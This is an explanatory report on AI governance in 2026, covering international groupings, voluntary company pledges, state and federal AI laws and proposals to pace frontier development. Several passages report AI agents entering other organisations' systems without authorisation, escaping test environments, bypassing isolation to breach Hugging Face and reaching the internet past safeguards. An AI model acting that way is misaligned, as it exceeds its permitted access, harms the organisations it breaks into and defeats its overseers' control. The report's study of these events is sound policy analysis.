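The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Council can bind all UN members, but the United States or China could veto any binding decision.

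### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based. Twelve of the founders were Asian and ten African, and Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

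Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to National Business Daily's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the Foreign Ministry said there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify.

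According to Xinhua's summary, the agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". A Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. This focus makes the organisation attractive to countries without their own AI developers, but gives China no new obligation to slow its developers.

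### Pax Silica

The United States leads a different sort of group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI among trusted partners. Neither India nor Brazil belonged at first, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. India signed in February 2026, as Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports, while Brazil later helped found the Shanghai organisation.

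The second paragraph of the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, as reproduced by NE Global, recalls President Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy". A copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that paragraph. Somebody may have removed it to make the declaration easier for other governments to sign. If so, the concession was small, since the paragraph imposed no obligations.

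In June 2026, 35 countries signed a further declaration on AI opportunity. By then Pax Silica had 24 members. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes a planned scheme, Pax Pass, that would speed up AI shipments through Panama for members only.

The San Francisco Declaration followed in November. Ten participants signed it, including the United States and India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Fewer than half the members of the American-led group signed, even though the declaration so far requires little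 more than meetings.

Pax Silica resembles the climate club Nordhaus proposed, except that it rewards countries for securing American supply chains rather than for limiting emissions. Access to chips may be the best inducement anyone could offer for accepting a limit on AI, but the United States is using it to secure supply chains instead.

### Governments that want international controls

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It listed 22 leaders at its launch. They represent 20 countries, not 22 as some reports stated, because two of the leaders are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

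The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They promise poorer countries access to the benefits of AI and to scientific expertise. Developing countries demanded similar promises before they joined the ozone treaty.

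Britain and France were not on the launch list, but seven weeks later both signed the Paris Declaration, which cites the Finnish and Norwegian call with approval, so they should not be counted as opponents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the other government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed in Paris, though the others may not have been at the meeting.

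The Paris Declaration has some firm commitments. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers promise to build in ways of shutting down models under their control. Other commitments are less firm. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

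OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the US government did not. Their signatures gave the other governments only some of what a US government signature would have provided, because the companies agreed to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For an American company, those would usually be authorities in Washington.

On 23 November, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. The summit's call to action dealt mainly with investment in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres leaves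 office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Britain hopes to get the two leading powers to agree to the same text. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that, after the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister's office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

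The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus. If Britain wants the whole group to adopt the compact, either country can refuse or ask for weaker wording. In 2025 the G20's leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the text. Britain could also proceed without the United States in 2027, but the resulting compact would add little to the Paris Declaration. Britain could instead write the compact for willing states only and invite the rest to join later.

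### Why the United States and China stay out

American officials mostly object to international AI rules in general, not to particular clauses. Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state, said when presenting the June declaration that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Kratsios in New Delhi and Vance in Paris had made much the same argument.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models for nearly three weeks. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology. So the Trump administration accepts that some models are dangerous enough to restrict, but does not want other governments to share in the decision.

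China says it objects to exclusive groups. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that after the San Francisco Declaration, China's Foreign Ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form blocs around it. That is a reasonable complaint about Pax Silica, which is partly meant to reduce dependence on China. It does not explain China's absence from the Finnish and Norwegian call, which any country's leader may endorse. China may prefer an organisation that it hosts, or may not want outsiders checking its developers. If governments built the institution the call describes, China would not host it, and outsiders would check Chinese developers.

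The United States and China did reach one agreement with each other. At their September 2026 summit, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. It could help if an AI system caused damage across a border and one government needed to know quickly whether the other had intended it. The agreement does not limit what either country trains or deploys. It needed only their consent, so no other government could delay it.

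No broader agreement immediately followed the summit. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by 2 October Trump had rejected those calls and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

### Are the absentees bargaining?

The policy analyst Anton Leicht disputes the view that the United States and China are strategic holdouts whom better terms should eventually win over. He argues that international AI governance is not fundamentally a coordination problem, meaning one in which governments want the same result but each hesitates to act without the others.

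Suppose two governments each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing. Each values the possible results as follows.

| Result for a government | If it faces a coordination problem | If it prefers to race |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 2 |
| It races while the other restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| It restrains while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a government should restrain its developers if it thinks the other government is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections, a hotline or a treaty that starts only when both ratify could raise its confidence above that threshold. In the second case, the government does better by racing whatever the other does, and even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave it worse off than no agreement. Diplomats could offer it compensation, but otherwise they would have to wait until it saw its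 interests differently.

American behaviour fits the second case better. The United States has not publicly said what it would want in return for joining a binding limit, whereas China and India stated their conditions before they joined the ozone treaty. Its position also changed with its government. It joined the Seoul statement in May 2024 but refused the Paris statement nine months later, after Trump took office, even though the Paris text contained less about severe risks. A better offer from other countries would probably not have changed the refusal.

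Some of this evidence is ambiguous, because a government that intends to bargain hard may also refuse to state its terms, and the administration's own restrictions show that it takes some dangers seriously. China is harder to classify because it says it wants global governance and objects to American export controls. It might accept limits on AI in exchange for chips, but it has not publicly offered to.

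Leicht's point matters most for deciding which problem to solve first. As long as a leading power sees no need for a limit, changing the voting rule or adding a fund will not produce one. If it came to see the need, it would still want assurance about its rival, and the coordination problem would return. Work on shared evaluation methods may change a government's view of the danger and would later help inspectors. The UN panel and the Paris signatories can do much of this work without American or Chinese consent.

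Smaller states look more like bargainers. At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The same meeting produced support for controls and requests for computing power, and a later agreement could plausibly trade one for the other.

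### What rival groups do to leverage

Kazakhstan helped found the Shanghai organisation, belongs to Pax Silica and endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Seven other countries on the call's launch list were in Pax Silica by June, including Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found that many middle powers were joining everything instead of choosing sides, according to Science and Technology Daily.

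Competition between groups should raise the payment such a state can ask for. Suppose joining a group is worth 10 to that group and costs the state 2. If there is only one group and the two sides split the surplus equally, the group pays the state 6, leaving it 4 ahead. If two groups want the state and it can join only one, they will bid the price up to nearly 10, leaving it almost 8 ahead. If it can join both and bargains with each separately, it gets 6 from each and ends up 8 ahead.

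So far, states can join both groups, and neither requires much of its members. This may be why the benefits on offer are mostly training, faster shipping and promises of access. States could demand more in return for joining if one group required members to leave the other, or if a limit on AI required real sacrifices. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it belongs to Pax Silica and signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. If a treaty needed Dutch export controls to work, the Dutch government could withhold those controls, which would be much more valuable than its signature.

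Rivalry also gives organisers a reason to keep their terms undemanding, because a group that insisted on strict testing or inspections could lose members to one that offered chips without conditions. Undemanding terms suit countries that want chips and have no frontier developers, but they make it less likely that either group will develop into a safety agreement.

Pax Silica excludes China, and the United States has stayed out of the Shanghai organisation, so a cap adopted by either group would leave the other group's leader free to keep training AI models. Each group may also make its leader less willing to compromise, because a government with dozens of partners has less to fear from being left out of a wider agreement.

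The groups could become useful if Washington and Beijing first agreed on a limit. Each could then press its partners to accept it, much as the United States pressed West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty after settling a draft with the Soviet Union. Countries that belong to both groups would get the same request from both sides, so they could no longer play one against the other.

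## AI companies that refuse safety commitments, and laws that bind them

AI companies have signed several sets of voluntary safety commitments since 2024, including the White House accord that President Trump announced in September 2026. A company can refuse such commitments, sign part of them, or sign and then fall short. Any of these may make it a laggard, a firm that has not adopted a safeguard most of its peers have. A laggard can take business from rivals that spend more time and money on safety.

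### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The promise was easier to sign because the companies chose the level themselves.

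By early 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, so eight of the 20 had none. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final version, released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, and published the final framework in August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first document describing the model's safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise, while Google said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text includes a commitment to public transparency but no deadline for reporting on each model, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

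Jennifer Wang and colleagues found similar unevenness when they used companies' disclosures to score 16 of them on earlier promises, made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent. Some companies may have had protections they did not disclose, so the low scores may partly reflect secrecy.

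Laggards can also weaken the promises that other companies make. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise to pause on its own, partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

### Why Meta could refuse Europe's code but not its law

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which has imposed legal duties on them since August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group.

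Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The Act still bound both companies after they refused. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and the European Commission warned that it might ask such developers for more information. From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

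### The White House accord

Meta took the opposite role in the United States a year later. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and circulated the draft. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for President Xi. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said that administration officials had helped shape the text.

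Trump and six company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026. Zuckerberg and Huang signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
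2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The text contains no penalties or timetable. Trump called it morally binding. Asked why the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,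 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree to, and Amodei said that with the right approach "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta's earlier objections to Europe's code do not apply to the accord, which is short and has no regulator to enforce it. Meta's two decisions are consistent if it wanted to avoid outside enforcement.

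Stan reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it. This is weak evidence that they oppose safety commitments, because both companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and all of Europe's code, and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration six weeks after the lunch.

It is hard to tell whether the six companies have kept their commitments, because the commitments have no deadline. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices before signing. In the weeks after signing, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access, which fits the third commitment.

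The first commitment is harder to keep. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. These companies' controls failed. An auditor could help if someone outside the company learned of the findings, but the accord has the auditor report to the board.

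### How a law changes the bargaining

Suppose that five companies develop frontier models and that a safeguard costs each company 3 units a year. Four have adopted it because they fear an accident or because their customers expect it, but the fifth has not. The fifth company saves 3 units and can release its models sooner, which lets it take business worth 1 unit from each of the other four. It is therefore 7 units better off than if it adopted the safeguard.

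The four leaders cannot buy its consent, because they would recover only 4 between them if it adopted the safeguard, and it would want at least 7. The public might gain far more than 7, but the public is not a party to the pledge.

Now suppose that a legislature requires all five companies to adopt the safeguard, with paperwork that costs each of them 0.2. The four leaders recover 1 each and end up 0.8 better off, so they have a reason to support the law. The laggard ends up 7.2 worse off, but the law can bind it without its consent if the penalty is credible. If regulators catch half of all violations, the laggard will comply only if the penalty for each one they catch exceeds 14.4.

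Some company behaviour fits this account. Anthropic endorsed California's law before it passed, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that company heads were calling for AI regulation in September 2026 while Trump and Congress showed little urgency. But asking for regulation in general commits a company to little, and a company may do so while opposing each actual bill.

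### Three state laws and what companies already did

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Duty for large developers in California | Practice before the law | What the law added |
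|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had each published one | A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Usual, though Google and xAI had been late | A deadline: the report must appear by the time of release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Companies chose which incidents to disclose, and when | Mostly new |
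| Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Some companies discussed internal use in public reports | Mostly new |
| Protect staff who report serious dangers | Uneven; until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it | A legal right |

The claim that such laws only codify what leading firms already do is therefore about half right. It holds for frameworks and release reports, which the law mainly requires firms to publish on time. The rules on incident reporting and staff protection added to what even the leading firms were doing.

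New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went furthest beyond what companies were already doing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Companies had often let outsiders test a model before release, but they had rarely paid anyone to check each year whether they followed their own rules. Two months after the governor signed the law, the six companies promised external audits in the White House accord, perhaps because they expected to have to undergo them anyway.

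Penalties are the weakest part of these laws. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million. If a developer expected to gain more than $1 million by releasing a model a week early, something else would have to deter it, such as bad publicity, fines for repeated violations, or the effect on its customers and investors.

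A law that binds AI companies to their own safety promises gives them a reason to write those promises narrowly. The first public dispute over compliance in California was about the wording of a company's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy.

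None of the three laws needed the laggard's consent, but each needed someone else's. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed that bill but Musk supported it, so a company that is slow to keep its pledges does not always oppose legislation. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to drop the prohibition and bring the rest closer to California's law. Companies have no vote on a law, but they can try to influence the people who do. Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, has helped to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

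### Powerful models below the compute threshold

Laws triggered by computing power, like a fixed training cap, weaken as training becomes more efficient. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10²⁶ operations each to train most of its 2026 models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

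In California, a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, and has enough revenue, must publish a framework and report incidents. It must publish a release report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore be subject to the law and still have no legal duty to report on most of the models it released in 2026, though it has long published such reports voluntarily. A laggard using equally efficient methods could release a comparable model without publishing a report, and if it had never trained a model above the threshold, it would have none of these duties. The law would then not remove its advantage over developers that report voluntarily.

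Suppose reaching a certain level of capability takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and better methods cut that number by three quarters each year. Next year the same capability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold, and the year after it takes 10²⁵, only just reaching the EU's. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold if it finds them capable enough. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them.

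Legislators could use other triggers. A threshold based on a developer's revenue or research spending would be harder to avoid through efficient training, but it would miss a small company with an exceptional model. A threshold based on test results would measure the danger most directly. However, a company would need to run the tests before it knew whether the law applied to it, and it might not try hard to get a high score.

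### Objections to writing current practice into law

One objection is that writing companies' existing practices into law may lock in a low standard. Companies wrote their frameworks when models were weaker, and a legislature that has just passed a law may not return to the subject for years. Defenders reply that SB 53 does not fix the content of a framework, and that large developers must review theirs every year. But a company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law requires companies to follow their current frameworks, but only public pressure stops them from weakening those frameworks. Illinois's audits do more to raise the standard, because they add a duty that most leading companies had not taken on.

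Another worry is that the largest firms will shape the rules to suit themselves. The White House accord gives some grounds for this, since the head of one developer drafted it and the signatories will meet to write further standards. A $2 million audit would take 20 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 million in revenue, but 0.4 percent for one with $500 million. The state laws largely spare smaller developers this burden by exempting them from the main duties. But the exemption also lets a well-funded laboratory with no product, and so no revenue, train a very powerful model while avoiding most of the rules.

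The objection about foreign and open-weight developers is harder to answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did not sign the Seoul commitments, trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. Anyone can download the model's weights, so a state cannot stop it from circulating by fining the company.

State laws cover domestic companies that release open weights if the companies are large enough, and the EU's exemption for open-source models excludes those that pose systemic risk. Governments can also put conditions on what public bodies buy or what cloud companies host. None of these measures would stop a determined user with their own chips. The laws still seem worth having where a risk is additive, or where companies they cover are the first to build the most dangerous models. For a weakest-link risk, they mainly delay the harm.

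### One senator's objection

On the day of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. This procedure passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, so the request failed. Roll Call reported the exchange from the Senate floor, and Warner's office gave the same account to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

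The bill would have gone well beyond the state laws. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also said Congress should not legislate hastily, a complaint that had some basis, since the bill did not yet have a number. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, doubted that companies approaching the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

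Cruz resembles a strategic holdout more than a spoiler, in the terms used for treaty talks. He named changes he wanted and said he was working on his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. No one has tested whether he would accept a strong bill that met his conditions. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

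An objection like this blocks a shortcut but does not defeat the bill. The Senate can still pass it by majority vote, just as the UN General Assembly can vote when consensus fails. But the majority leader decides which bills get time on the floor, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, which gives him more lasting influence over AI bills than a single objection does. So several people besides the objector can stop a federal AI law, and the public often cannot tell which of them did.

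### Federal pre-emption of state laws

The main thing Republicans and some companies now want in return for a federal standard is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has so far refused to grant pre-emption on its own. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, as Senator Warner's office later reminded the White House.

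Trump then bypassed Congress with a December 2025 executive order threatening to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws the administration opposed, and Schatz and other Democrats introduced a bill to cancel it, according to Maui Now. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of losing money may discourage states from passing new ones. The administration has also asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, in a proposal that AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises.

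Members of Congress have since tried to combine pre-emption with new federal duties:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The override would have covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
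- In July Obernolte put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

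None of these had become law by early December 2026. California's law was in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

State laws change what a company can expect if federal talks fail. Suppose that a company loses nothing if there are no rules, 3 under a single federal law, and 5 under several different state laws. Without state laws, it does best by blocking the federal bill. Once the states have acted, blocking the bill would mean losing 5, so it should accept the federal law and lose 3 instead. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without imposing federal duties, the company's loss would return to zero, and it would again do best by blocking.

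The terms of the override therefore matter as much as the federal duties. A three-year override would give companies a reason to keep negotiating, because states could act again if Congress failed to renew the federal rules, while a permanent override would remove that pressure. Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, as Illinois has with audits, but companies would still face the patchwork of state laws that Cruz wants to remove.

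## Plans for AI companies to slow down together

The pledges that AI companies made in Seoul and at the White House do not limit how fast a company may develop new models. In 2026, staff and executives at several companies called for such a limit, usually on condition that their rivals accept it too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

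### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. Its website lists 1,171 signatories from frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

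According to the statement, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all together. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Employees who sign it also cannot commit their employers. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

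Dean Ball, one of the signatories, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan to slow AI development. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Pacing, as he defined it, would let training continue while giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they were.

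The first step is to embed outside evaluators in each company, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this on its own. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluation group METR had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

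The second step is for frontier developers in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Every leading developer would have to consent, and Amodei expected some forms of coordination to need government support because of legal obstacles.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of agreement that Amodei thought possible. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement.

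Amodei did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order. But evaluators alone do not slow a company down, and the measures that would slow the whole industry come in the second and third steps, where a rival or a foreign government can refuse.

### What the other companies said

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay "points towards the right path forward" but added that "the details need working through."

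Meta was not one of the four companies in Berkowitz's account. Its AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had written that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for", but this was a personal comment on the July statement and did not commit Meta to anything.

Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would adopt them too. He also saw no need to wait for legislation before working on safety. But none of the three replies specified how much slower development should be, or for how long. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it. A company can therefore endorse pacing and still object to every specific rule.

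### The November proposals

Amodei became more specific on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
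4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would also let the government block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. For the fifth principle, Lifland (2026) indicates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei would rather hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities than cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

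Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, reports that the company also postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet.

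| Measure | Whom it bound in early December 2026 | Whose consent it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, under their own arrangements | Congress, to require them of every US developer |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic | Nobody's |
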